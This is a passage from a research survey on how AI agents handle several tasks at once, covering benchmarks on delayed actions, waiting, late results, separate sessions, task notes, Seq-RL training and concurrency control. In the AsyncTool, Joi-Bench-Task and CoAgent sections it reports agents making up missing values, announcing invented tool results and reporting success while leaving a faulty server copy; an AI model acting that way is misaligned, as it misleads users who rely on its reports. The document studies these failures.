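The cloud model's success hardly changed, and success on the other machine rose slightly, from 47 to 51. Repeated runs differed by up to six tasks, so both changes could be due to chance. Running eight tasks at once therefore doesn't necessarily lower success if each agent has only one task and the model has enough capacity. The tasks differ from those in AOS-Bench, so we can't tell from the comparison how much each system there lost by managing the work itself.

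The local model shows why throughput should be reported with the success rate. Its successes per hour more than doubled, but it finished 12 tasks instead of 35. Most of its failures came from errors when concurrent tasks competed for the memory that holds their histories.

### Problems with the comparison

The gaps in AOS-Bench reflect differences in machine access, time limits and instructions as well as scheduling decisions. A task run alone had the whole machine and up to 90 minutes. The tasks in a medium workload therefore had up to 15 hours in total when run separately, but only two and a half hours when run together. Only the workload prompt told the agent to "complete as many tasks as possible, as fast as possible", which may have made it less careful.

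Some verifiers also conflicted with one another. In five of the ten medium workloads, two tasks had to write different results to the same file, and the verifiers read that file only at the end. Each task could pass alone, but the two never both passed in the same workload. This lowered every system's medium score by at least 3.9 to 6.4 points, which is more than Opus's entire loss and could account for much of Kimi's, but is far too little to explain the losses of GLM and DeepSeek. Some heavy workloads contained the same task more than once, which could raise scores because a file produced for one copy could help another pass.

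The size of each loss is uncertain because there were only ten medium and five heavy workloads, and many of them share tasks. It is more certain that every system did worse on the heavy workloads, since the researchers' intervals for all five losses exclude zero, although they describe these intervals as a coarse check.

The benchmark also leaves out deadlines, priorities and dependencies, and its dispatcher assigns tasks in order of arrival. The close result for the fixed limit may therefore not carry over to work where order matters.

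*The Agent's First Day* (Fu, Mei and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in 50 simulated office scenarios with two to six tasks each. An agent might have to leave its work for a scheduled meeting and learn of a new task only there. Gemini 3 Flash completed 50% of the tasks in two-task scenarios and 36% in six-task scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4 went from 25% to 24%, and GPT-5.1 from 20% to 21%. There were only about ten scenarios of each size. The researchers did not run the tasks alone, so these figures don't show the gap between single-task and multi-task performance.

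Models that completed more tasks overall were not always better at dropping other work at a set time. On tasks that required this, Qwen3-VL-235B met 73% of the checkpoints, the best result of the six models compared, although it completed only 14% of all tasks. GPT-5.1 completed 23% of all tasks but met only 46% of these checkpoints.

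## Remembering delayed actions and using results that arrive late

When the small company's data job finishes, the agent may be fixing the login bug. It has to remember to check the job's output, although nothing in the code it is editing mentions the job. Psychologists call this prospective memory, the ability to remember to do something at a future time or cue while busy with something else. The situation a result describes may also have changed by the time it arrives, so the agent has to work out whether the result still applies and which finished work it affects.

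How much the agent has to remember depends partly on the harness. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) describes a harness that immediately reports that a slow job is running and delivers the result later, so the agent doesn't need to keep checking. The harness must send the result to the run that started the job, or it could turn up in an unrelated conversation. Such a harness doesn't help with the colleague's sales figures, because they arrive in an inbox that the agent has to remember to check.

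### A week of delayed actions

Psychologists use Virtual Week, a board game that Peter Rendell and Fergus Craik introduced in 2000, to test people's prospective memory. Players roll a die to move around the board, and each circuit represents one day. They must make everyday choices, such as what to have for breakfast, while remembering to carry out other tasks. In the children's version described in *Prospective memory in the developmental age*, a player might have to use an inhaler at 11:00 and 21:00 (a time-based task) and take antibiotics at breakfast and dinner (an event-based task). Scores improved steadily between the ages of 7 and 11, and 12-year-olds made only occasional errors.

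*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) adapted the game for agents in July. Its simulated week has 80 steps and 81 scored delayed actions. At each step, the agent reads a short scene and chooses one of three everyday activities, such as pouring coffee. It also sees a menu of delayed actions and selects any that are due. At one breakfast, the menu includes taking an antibiotic, which is due, and finishing an intake form, which must wait until an appointment portal posts it. The menu also contains decoys.

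The agent can't see the time or its messages unless it asks for them. This information is in 11 hidden channels, including a clock, an inbox and the appointment portal, and 15 of the actions depend on a channel other than the clock. The agent learns of seven actions at least a day before they are due. Eleven changes of plan cancel, replace or reschedule earlier instructions.

This is easier than office work in one respect, because the menu shows the text of each action at every step. The agent has to judge when an action is due but doesn't have to remember that the action exists. In the computer version of Virtual Week described in *A comparison of single-domain and multidomain executive functions cognitive training*, players have to click a button before choosing a task from the list.

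### Missed actions and false alarms

An agent could catch most of the due actions by selecting as much of the menu as possible at every step. Liu and Gabriel therefore count false alarms (FP) as well as correct selections (TP) and due actions the agent didn't select (FN), and combine them over the whole week in an F1 score:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Suppose three actions are due. An agent that selects two of them and nothing else has an F1 of 80%. If it selects one of them and one irrelevant action, its F1 is 40%. An action taken a step late counts as both a miss when it was due and a false alarm when it was taken.

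Agents that behave very differently can have similar scores. An agent that carries out 50 of the 81 actions with no false alarms scores 76%, and one that carries out 70 with 40 false alarms scores 73%. The first would suit a user whose delayed actions are payments, and the second might suit a user who mostly wants reminders.

Liu and Gabriel tested eight models in eight set-ups. Their abstract gives 65.1% as the score of a GPT-5.4 agent, but the results tables show that this is the average of all eight models in the best set-up. GPT-5.4 scored 79.1% in that set-up. Several of the other models are small, so the average is a poor measure of how well a strong agent performs.

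The table compares six of the set-ups. False alarms and queries are totals for the eight models.

| Set-up | Average F1 | False alarms | Queries of hidden channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 60.0% | 199 | 106 |
| To-do list | 62.8% | 134 | 118 |
| Reminders the agent can turn on or off | 65.1% | 178 | 130 |
| Reminders every 60 minutes | 56.6% | 422 | 172 |
| Reminders every 30 minutes | 57.8% | 489 | 203 |
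| Three subagents and a coordinator | 45.2% | 273 | 1,661 |

The reminders suggest channels to check but don't reveal which actions are due. Reminders every 30 minutes helped agents carry out 60% of the actions that required checking the clock, up from 46% with no aid. But the agents also acted at the wrong time much more often, which outweighed the benefit.

Optional reminders raised the average by 5.1 points, but almost three quarters of this gain came from one small model, Qwen3-8B, which went from 42.0% to 71.9%. Three of the other seven models did worse with the reminders. Each model had only one run per set-up, so much of the gain could be luck.

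The to-do list helped six of the eight models and reduced false alarms by a third. But it could hold only five items, and agents had instructions to keep the most urgent ones, so they may have dropped actions planned for later days. Agents with the list carried out 21 of 56 such actions, compared with 25 without it, though this difference is too small to be conclusive.

Agents did worst on actions that depended on hidden channels other than the clock. With reminders every 30 minutes, they carried out only about 16% of these actions. In one run without aids, GPT-5.4 missed an action because it never opened the channel with an update about a library hold. More checking doesn't solve the problem by itself, since the set-up with three subagents made 1,661 queries and caught only 5% of these actions. After seeing an update, an agent still has to connect it with the action that depends on it.

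### Remembering an instruction and acting on it

A model can remember an instruction and still not act on it. In *TriggerBench* (2026), models with 100,000 tokens of history could recall nearly everything when asked directly, but were much less likely to act on it unprompted.

The opposite mistake is to act because a memory seems relevant. In *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents*, Bei, Liu and colleagues (2026) added several memory systems to agents in PM-Bench. With one of them, Claude Haiku 4.5 carried out 49 actions on time, up from 39, but its false alarms rose from 46 to 67. In another case, two memory systems retrieved notes about a call to an insurance desk and proposed the call too early. One of them proposed it again after the user had cancelled it.

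Bei and colleagues' own system keeps a separate list of pending intentions. Each entry records the goal, any condition for acting and the supporting messages, and the system deletes a one-off intention after the agent acts on it. With this list, GPT-4o's F1 rose from 48% to 70%, and its false alarms fell from 19 to 5. Claude Sonnet 4.5's F1 rose from 52% to 76%, but the Claude agents also received guidance based on the evaluator's feedback after each simulated day. These results all come from the same simulated week, so the system may help less with other kinds of delayed action.

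### Waiting for one event

An agent that waits for a single event has less to remember, but it can still give up too early or use too many resources checking. *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 100 separate tasks on ten simulated websites. In one task, the agent has to watch a jobs page and apply for any new role that requires Kubernetes. In 20 of the tasks, the event never happens, and the agent passes only if it is still watching when time runs out.

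Some tasks also require the agent to remember the initial state, such as when a user asks to be told once three more emails have reached the junk folder. Older and smaller models had particular trouble with these tasks, but GPT-5.4 did not.

The researchers compared two waiting tools. A sleep tool pauses the agent for a fixed time. Once a second, a wait-for tool compares the page's text with an earlier copy and has the model judge whether any change meets the user's condition. The table gives the results for GPT-5.4.

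| Longest wait | Tool | Tasks completed | Median cost per task | Median reaction time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | Sleep | 68 | $1.17 | 42 seconds |
| 10 minutes | Wait-for | 75 | $0.23 | 52 seconds |
| 40 minutes | Sleep | 56 | $4.65 | 39 seconds |
| 40 minutes | Wait-for | 69 | $0.48 | 55 seconds |

Agents with the sleep tool often paused for only 5 to 10 seconds or not at all, which explains the cost. In the 40-minute version, they failed mostly because they ended the task before the event. In the shorter version, they did better on tasks that required opening pages or taking other actions while watching, completing 60% against 50% with the wait-for tool. The wait-for tool monitors only the open page, so it is less useful when the agent has to look in several places.

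Both tools also block the agent until they return. This does no harm when the agent has only one task, but the small company's agent could do nothing else during the two-hour data job unless the check ran in the background.

### Working while a result is pending

*Robotouille* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Leong and colleagues, 2025) was an early test of whether agents use waiting time well. In its simulated kitchen, an agent making a burger should start cooking the patty before it cuts the lettuce. GPT-4o completed 47% of the tasks that had no delays and 11% of those that did.

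The tasks with delays also took more steps, an average of 43 instead of 30, and some involved new recipes such as soup. About half of the failures in these tasks came from breaking the rule that each kitchen station can hold only one item. The result therefore can't show how much harder the waiting itself made the tasks. Each run also had one overall goal, even when the agent had to prepare two dishes.

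*AsyncTool* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent two or three separate tasks per run and delays the result of every tool call. While one result is pending, the agent can call a tool for another task. *AsyncTool* tests concurrent persistence more directly than Robotouille or SentinelBench because the agent has to keep track of partial results for each task.

GPT-4.1, the best of the 19 models, completed 67% of the individual tasks but finished every task in only 38% of runs. This gap isn't evidence that the tasks interfered with each other, because if their outcomes were independent, 45% of two-task runs and 30% of three-task runs would succeed completely. Shi and colleagues did find that models performed worse when results were delayed than when the same kind of run returned them immediately.

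Weaker models often continued a task before the result they needed had arrived, and sometimes made up the missing values. Some models, mostly small ones, worked on the latest task and neglected earlier ones, especially when there were three tasks. Others used a tool from the wrong task, such as a flight-booking tool in the middle of a data-processing job. An agent with only one task can also make up values, but the last two errors require more than one task.

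Commercial voice agents also lose track of requests. In *Joi-Bench-Task* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a user makes five requests at once, and the results take 5 to 60 seconds to arrive. Five agents reported all the results in 80% of conversations on average. When the user added a sixth request during the wait, they reported all six in 59%. If the agents were equally reliable on each request, the extra one would have lowered the rate only to about 77% (0.8 to the power of 6/5).

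The missed request was rarely the new one, since each agent reported the new request's result in 75–100% of conversations. Two agents also announced made-up results after a change of plan, sometimes while the tools were still running. With only 20 conversations per agent in each condition, the exact rates are uncertain, but completion fell for all five agents.

### Results that describe an earlier state

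Async-RBench tests how agents revise their work when results arrive late. Zeng and colleagues divide its 200 tasks equally among eight scenarios. In five of them, a subagent's result is late but authoritative, outdated, in conflict with another result, duplicated, or incomplete. In the other three, a subagent fails, the scope of the task changes, or an important result is delayed as resources shrink. A controller holds back each result until the main agent has done the work that the result might affect.

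One task with an outdated result involves a security fix for Bottle, a library for building websites. The agent has to repair two branches (parallel versions) of the code. In a recorded run, the events were as follows:

1. A subagent removed unwanted material from the project's history. This gave both branches new revision identifiers.
2. A report from another subagent then arrived with a patch that had passed its tests. The identifiers in the report were the old ones.
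3. The main agent checked the repaired code in the current repository, and the check passed.

The report was the newest message, but its test results described code that was no longer current. The right response was to use the patch, which was still useful, and repeat the test. An agent that always trusted the latest message would have treated the new code as tested, while one that rejected everything outdated would have discarded the patch. In another task, an old offer arrives after the agent has saved a new agreement to buy goods for $42. The agent should keep the agreement and ignore the offer.

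A duplicate needs no response. If the company's agent receives two notices that the data job has finished, it shouldn't send the output to the client twice. Zeng and colleagues score each response from 0 to 100, giving equal weight to how the agent responded and whether the outcome was right. The average score was 40.2 for outdated results and 8.6 for duplicates.

However, an agent gets zero if it ends the run before the result arrives. A duplicate can arrive only after the original, so the agent has more time to end the run first. Some of the low score may therefore come from stopping early rather than repeating work.

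Nine agents completed an average of 26.0% of the tasks when results arrived one at a time while they worked, and 29.7% when all the results arrived together after every subagent had finished. Most of the individual losses, which ranged from 1.0 to 6.0 points, could be due to chance, but all nine agents did worse when results arrived one at a time.

Part of the loss may come from agents that act before they have what they need. In one scheduling task, Qwen3.5 27B needed two sets of plans but gave its final answer while still waiting for a subagent to return one of them. This ended the run and cancelled the subagent. In a database task, two agents started before any report had arrived and filled in missing records from assumptions. Both succeeded when the results arrived together.

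When Zeng and colleagues told three agents to rebuild their plans after every result, response scores rose by only 2.6 to 3.5 points, and the agents made 7.5–10.2% more model calls. The researchers didn't report whether the agents rebuilt their plans, so some may have ignored the instruction.

Async-RBench tests parts of one task, so it is only indirectly relevant to concurrent persistence. It provides evidence that agents handle late results badly even when all the results serve the same goal. An agent with several goals must also work out which task each result belongs to, which the benchmark doesn't test.

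### Which demands a single task can include

Even one reply can require prospective memory. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026), models followed formatting instructions 2–21% less often when they also had to solve a problem. Compliance fell most for instructions about how to end the reply and barely changed for instructions to avoid something.

Most of the other demands can also occur in one long task, as the table shows.

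| Demand | Example in one long task | Extra difficulty with several tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Act at a later time or cue | Reopen a website after an update | The cue comes during unrelated work |
| Keep waiting | Watch for a test server to become free | The agent must choose other work and then return |
| Recognise an outdated result | Retest a patch after the code changes | One change may affect some tasks and not others |
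| Ignore a duplicate | Avoid running an update twice | Results for similar tasks may look like duplicates |
| Match a result to its goal | Not needed, since there is only one goal | A result may seem to fit several tasks |

Only the last demand requires more than one goal, but having several tasks can also make delayed actions easier to forget. Within one task, a missing result often blocks the next step, which reminds the agent to get it. For example, an agent working on the quarterly report will find the sales figures missing when it needs them. If it is working on the login bug instead, it can fix the bug, pass every test and stop without being reminded of the data job. Even a single task doesn't always provide a reminder, since an agent can finish an update and forget to reopen the website.

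PM-Bench gives the agent several unfinished goals at once, since each delayed action can succeed or fail separately. But each action takes only one step, and the work in between is a choice such as whether to pour coffee or toast bread, so the agent never has to resume a half-finished job. Liu and Gabriel also didn't test the actions one at a time, so their results can't show how much harder it is to remember an action alongside 80 others.

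A more direct test would give an agent the same delayed action, such as checking a job's output after two hours, under three conditions. While waiting, the agent would have no other work, more work on the same task, or an equal amount of work on a different task. Comparing the last two conditions would show whether the agent is more likely to forget the action when it switches tasks than when it is just busy.

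## Whether separate sessions, task notes or training remove the problem

The small company could open a new session for each job, as Anthropic advises, and have an ordinary program start or resume each session when there is something to do. Every agent would then have a single task, and an agent that has seen only one report can't put sales figures into the wrong one. On this view, developers create the problem of concurrent persistence by putting many tasks into one conversation, and single-task scores are enough to predict how well the work will go.

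### When fresh sessions are enough

This objection is right if four conditions hold:

- no task needs the result of another
- no task changes files, accounts or other state that another task uses
- every task has as much time, memory and processing capacity as it had in the test
- something outside the agents decides when to start and resume each session

The multi-task gap should then be zero. Han and Saikumar tested a cloud model under conditions close to these, and its success rate hardly changed with eight tasks at a time.

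The company's three jobs don't all meet the last condition, because a person or an agent still has to match the colleague's sales figures to the report and reopen the report's session. An agent that handles this matching and reopening for all three jobs needs concurrent persistence, however well the sessions are separated.

Fresh sessions also don't remove all the losses when tasks compete for a machine. In AOS-Bench, agents lost points even when they could delegate to subagents. When Zhu and colleagues gave GLM-5.3 a separate session for each task and a limit of two, it still scored about 18 points lower than it did in isolation on medium workloads and 17 points lower on heavy ones. The tasks still shared a time limit, a machine and a folder.

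### What a new session needs to know

A half-finished task needs a handover unless the harness can reopen its old session with the full history. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) measured how well six models continue another agent's work. In 739 synthetic tasks, the models had to respect a user's earlier choices, use an order service, or keep a progress report on changes to files. In some tasks, the earlier agent had already updated the address on an order, so the new agent shouldn't update it again.

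Each model received only the end of the earlier conversation, a structured note of the same length, or the full history. The note listed facts, commitments, completed actions and remaining work. GPT-5.4 met every requirement in 44.7% of tasks with the end of the conversation, 52.1% with the note and 57.9% with the full history. The other five models also did best with the full history and worst with the end of the conversation.

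A good note therefore recovers part of what a reset loses. The losses would probably be smaller in ordinary work, because the researchers kept only tasks that depend on the history. The notes had an advantage in the tasks about files, because the model that wrote them had information about which fields the answer would need.

Different kinds of work need different notes. According to *CompAct-Bench* (2026), files preserve the effects of earlier actions in coding tasks, so a summary mainly needs to record decisions, rejected alternatives and next steps. In search tasks, more of the progress exists only in the conversation, so the summary needs to record more of it.

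### Separate histories within one session

A harness can also keep tasks apart without starting new sessions. Chang and colleagues built a tool that does this for Switch-SWE, where separate copies of the code had not been enough to prevent losses. The tool consists of a router and a set of task notes.

The router selects which parts of the conversation the agent receives. When a request arrives, an auxiliary model assigns it to a known task or a new one, using the request's goal, any file paths in it and the user's earlier messages. The agent then receives the history of that task and related ones, along with any general instructions. If the router's confidence is below 0.8, the agent receives the whole conversation.

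Each task's note records its goal, constraints, progress, pending work, relevant files and uncertainties. It separates the user's requirements from tool results and from the agent's unverified claims. When the agent returns to a task, it receives that task's note and the selected history.

The table gives the percentage of focus tasks solved, and the gap in percentage points.

| Model | Set-up | Uninterrupted | Interrupted | Gap |
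|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | No tool | 46.5 | 31.5 | 15.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Router | 45.5 | 42.5 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Router and notes | 46.0 | 47.0 | −1.0 |
| GLM-5.3 | No tool | 49.0 | 43.0 | 6.0 |
| GLM-5.3 | Router | 49.5 | 46.5 | 3.0 |
| GLM-5.3 | Router and notes | 49.5 | 48.5 | 1.0 |

With the full tool, both agents did about as well with interruptions as without them. Their uninterrupted scores barely changed, so the tool did not simply make them better at programming. Most of the improvement came from the router, which accounts for 11 of DeepSeek's 15.5 points and 3.5 of GLM's 5.5. The notes added nine solved tasks for DeepSeek and four for GLM. Some of that gain could be luck, because each agent ran each task only once per set-up.

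The router also removed most of the difference between near and far interruptions. With it, DeepSeek solved 42% of the interrupted near tasks and 43% of the far ones, and GLM solved 46% and 47%. This suggests that far interruptions had done more harm because of the mixed conversation, not because the far tasks were harder to finish.

These results partly support the objection, since separating the histories removed nearly all of the loss. But with the tool, the harness had to take over the model's job of working out which task each request belonged to and keeping a record of every unfinished task.

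Matching requests to tasks is fairly easy in Switch-SWE because every request names its task's folder. Jaye and colleagues give a harder example, in which a user asks for an update to "the Q4 spreadsheet" while the agent has both a sales report and an engineering report in progress. A router that chose the wrong report would hide the history the agent needs. Chang and colleagues also designed the tool around failures they had seen in Switch-SWE, so it may help less with other kinds of work.

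### Planning, isolation and saved examples

CORPGEN, the harness from the Microsoft paper, also helps the agent decide what to do next. It draws up a monthly plan, derives a daily list of 6 to 12 tasks with priorities and dependencies, and has the agent choose from that list in each work cycle. The agent can switch tasks only between cycles. If it fails at a task three times, it moves on to another.

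The harness delegates research and screen control to subagents, which work in their own contexts and return only their results. It clears the main agent's working memory after each cycle and stores plans, summaries and reflections elsewhere. At the start of the next cycle, it retrieves a few of them. When the context passes 4,000 tokens, the harness shortens routine observations but keeps tool calls, errors and changes to a task's state word for word.

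It also saves the steps of successful tasks. When the agent later works in the same application, it sees the most similar examples.

Jaye and colleagues tested these components by adding them one after another to UFO2. The table gives the number of tasks completed, calculated from the published rates.

| Set-up | Excel (of 11) | Word (of 9) | PowerPoint (of 7) | Several applications (of 19) | Total (of 46) |
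|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UFO2 alone | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Planning and context management added | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Tools for planning and tracking added | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Saved examples added | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 7 |

The agent completed three of the five additional tasks after a step that added both saved examples and feedback from an AI judge. An agent with only one presentation to edit could benefit just as much from an example of a similar edit, so this gain isn't specific to concurrent work. The components that Jaye and colleagues designed for concurrency accounted for the other two tasks. At every step, the agent completed only one of the 19 tasks that span several applications, which are the tasks most like the office work the paper describes.

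The numbers are also too small to be sure of an improvement, since Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.16 for 2 of 46 against 7 of 46. In the load experiment, CORPGEN with UFO2 completed only 4 of the 46. Showing that planning and isolation help with concurrency in particular would require testing them on single tasks as well and finding that the benefit grows with the number of tasks.

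### Training in long sessions

Froger and colleagues changed the model instead of the harness. Their method, Seq-RL, uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and behaviour that earned a high reward becomes more likely. Such training usually starts each task from an empty session, but Seq-RL starts from one that already contains about 100,000 tokens of earlier work, in which only about a quarter of the tasks succeeded. From that point, Muse Glimmer-30B attempts a series of six phone-assistant tasks eight separate times.

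The reward for a task also depends on how later tasks turn out. If *r*ᵢ is the score on task *i* itself, the reward for every task except the last has the form

*R*ᵢ = 0.85 *r*ᵢ + 0.15 × (average score on the later tasks)

Suppose the agent saves a script that solves the current task but misses some contacts. If the agent reuses the script on later tasks and therefore averages 0.2 on them, the reward for the current task is 0.88. A script that retrieves every contact might raise the later average to 0.8 and the reward to 0.97. The reward for the last task is its own score.

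The table gives success rates on the coding tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, in percent, for five versions of the model.

| Training | Fresh sessions | Shared session | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of this training | 45.8 | 25.6 | 20.2 |
| Single tasks, empty sessions | 46.3 | 24.4 | 21.9 |
| Single tasks after a long history | 47.6 | 41.3 | 6.3 |
| Six tasks in series, empty sessions | 47.6 | 36.9 | 10.7 |
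| Seq-RL | 48.0 | 42.0 | 6.0 |

Seq-RL reduced the gap to 6.0 points, whereas single-task training slightly widened it. All versions trained on the same phone tasks, none of which involved coding, so what the model learned carried over to a different kind of work. In shared coding sessions, the Seq-RL model ran tests in an average of 2.7 turns per task, up from about 1.1.

This is good evidence that the gap depends on the model. All five versions used the same harness. Their scores in fresh sessions were within 2.2 points of each other, too close to distinguish the best version from the worst, but their scores in shared sessions ranged from 24.4% to 42.0%.

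Little of this improvement in accuracy came from the reward for later tasks. Nearly all of it came from the long history, since training on single tasks after a long history reduced the gap to 6.3 points. Training on tasks in series mainly led to shorter output. Across the three sets of tasks, the model trained with Seq-RL used 21–41% fewer output tokens than the one trained with the long history alone.

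Even after Seq-RL, the model did better in fresh sessions than in a shared one, so starting a new session for each independent coding task still makes sense. Starting afresh is less attractive when later work builds on earlier work, as it does in the MemoryArena benchmark. There, Seq-RL raised success on physics problems from 35% to 55%, while single-task training lowered it to 25%. These experiments used one small model and did not test returning to unfinished tasks, so the method's effect on interleaved work is unknown.

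### Separate agents that change the same things

Separate sessions keep one task's history out of another's, but the agents may still change the same files or servers. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an example in which two agents worked on the same group of servers. One had to repair every service running a faulty version of its software, while the other had to prepare a trial copy of one of those services for a later release.

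1. The repair agent listed the faulty services.
2. The release agent looked up the version of the service it had to copy, which was still the faulty one.
3. The release agent created the copy with the faulty version.
4. The repair agent fixed every service on its list, which didn't include the copy.

Both agents reported success, but the copy was still faulty and would have received customer traffic at the next release. If the agents had worked one after the other, in either order, the copy would have ended up with the right version.

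Lyu and colleagues conclude that "no stronger model would act differently". That seems too strong, because the repair agent saw the new copy in its final check and decided that it was outside the task. A more careful agent might have checked the copy's version. But neither agent had mixed up its tasks or forgotten anything, so fresh sessions would not have helped.

The researchers also built ten pairs of conflicting tasks and ran each pair ten times. Without coordination, only 13% of runs ended in a state the agents could have reached by working one after the other. Because the researchers designed the tasks to conflict, this result shows how much damage conflicts can do, not how often they occur.

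### The case for concurrency control

*Position* argues that developers should build concurrency control into systems with several agents. Databases have long used it to keep data consistent when several users change it at once. Agents are prone to conflicts because they may reason for minutes between reading a file and changing it, while a tool call takes milliseconds. If another agent changes the file in that time, the first acts on outdated information. If both edit the same original version, whichever saves last can erase the other's work.

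*Position* argues against relying on better models to sort out such conflicts, because with enough agents conflicts become almost certain however good the model is. If each pair of agents has an independent 1% chance of a conflict, the chance of at least one is 36% with 10 agents (45 pairs) and 99% with 30 (435 pairs). Conflicts will therefore happen, but a good agent might still notice and repair many of them.

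The paper has weaker evidence for how many failures have this cause. It takes failure categories from earlier studies, such as "inter-agent misalignment" (36.9% of failures in one study), and attributes them to outdated or inconsistent information without testing whether concurrency control would have prevented the failures. It also limits its claim to agents that read or change shared state, and predicts less risk where tasks use separate inputs. This is consistent with fresh sessions being enough for such tasks.

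Unmodified database methods work poorly for agents. In tests by Lyu and colleagues, locking whatever one agent was using made the other wait so long that the pair finished only 1.04 times as fast as when working one after the other. Restarting an agent whenever its information became outdated was slower than working one after the other and used 1.83 times as many tokens.

One method notifies an agent when something it has read changes, and the agent decides which of its steps to redo. With it, pairs of agents finished 1.4 times as fast as when they worked in turn and were correct almost as often, but used 15% more tokens. In about five of 100 runs, an agent misjudged whether a notification mattered, so the method still depends on the model's judgment. It also has to hold back emails and payments, which can't be undone, until conflicting work is finished.

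A harness can send such notifications only if it tracks what each agent has read. *Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2026) points out that current multi-agent systems don't, and that conflicts appear even in simple coding tasks.

For code, a simpler remedy is to give each agent its own copy. Geng and Neubig (2026), in *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, divided large programming tasks among several agents running Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one set-up, each agent had its own copy of the code, and its changes were merged into the main version. In another, the agents shared a folder and were told not to interfere with each other's work. The table gives average scores in percent.

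| Benchmark | One agent | Several agents, shared folder | Several agents, separate copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBench (reproducing research papers) | 57.2 | 55.5 | 63.3 |
| Commit0-Lite (writing Python libraries) | 53.1 | 56.1 | 59.1 |

Separate copies did better than a shared folder on both benchmarks, but they cost about twice as much as a single agent on PaperBench and four times as much on Commit0-Lite, and they saved no time. Merging can also miss a conflict that shows up in neither the text nor the tests, and a live group of servers can't be copied this way.

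### What went wrong with parallel subagents

Subagents often share a workspace. In their October study of parallel subagents, Li and colleagues examined all 1,062 runs in which agents could use subagents and found 804 coordination problems in 650 of them. Of these problems, 33.2% involved shared state or merging. In one run, two subagents each deleted and recreated the same temporary folder, and one continued with the other's test data without noticing.

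Dependencies between the subagents' work also caused trouble. One subagent wrote a function that returned file permissions as a number, while another wrote tests that expected text such as "755". Such mismatches produced nine failures when the main agent first tested the combined program. In another run, a subagent overwrote the main agent's program, but the main agent noticed, reconciled the two versions and still passed the official test.

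When subagents were allowed, two agents solved a smaller share of tasks, by up to 11.9 percentage points, and both declines were statistically significant. Codex's share rose by 2.3 points, which could be due to chance, and it used 24.1 million tokens per solved task, compared with 7.7 million without subagents. Subagents saved at least a fifth of the time in only 46 of the 366 cases that agents solved both with and without them.

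Subagents were useful when they worked on clearly separate parts, tried alternative solutions or checked the main agent's work. When Codex had to rebuild a game environment, it combined its own version with a subagent's and passed 292 of 391 tests. Its attempt without subagents passed none. The subagents in this study all worked on parts of one task, so they had more reason to work on the same files than agents with unrelated tasks would.

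### Model, harness and environment

DeepSeek's gap in Switch-SWE disappeared when only the harness changed, and Muse Glimmer's gap fell by 14 points when only the model's training changed. In the server example, the loss depended on the order in which two agents acted. A multi-task gap therefore depends on the combination of model, harness and environment, and benchmark results that present it as a property of the model alone are likely to mislead. A model that confuses tasks in one harness may do well in another that sorts its history.

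To find out where a loss comes from, a tester could run the same tasks in four ways:

| Run | History | Files, machine and time limit | Who keeps track of the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each task alone | Fresh | Separate | The tester |
| Separate sessions | Fresh | Shared | An outside program |
| One session with task notes | Shared, but sorted by the harness | Shared | The agent and its harness |
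| One plain session | Shared | Shared | The agent |

The difference in performance between running each task alone and running the tasks in separate sessions measures the effect of sharing resources and files. The further loss in one plain session measures the effect of a shared history and of leaving the agent to manage the work. The run with task notes shows how much of that further loss a better harness can recover. Repeating the comparison with other models in the same harness would show how much depends on the model.

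The benchmark should name the model and the harness, and report cost, time and any damage to other tasks alongside the scores. *Position* also recommends varying how often agents need the same resource and counting the conflicts. A system that succeeds 70% of the time might fail another 20% of its runs just because of outdated information, and the success rate wouldn't show this. If agents score as well in separate sessions as they do on tasks run alone, and the user has an outside program to run those sessions, the objection holds for that workload and the single-task score is enough.
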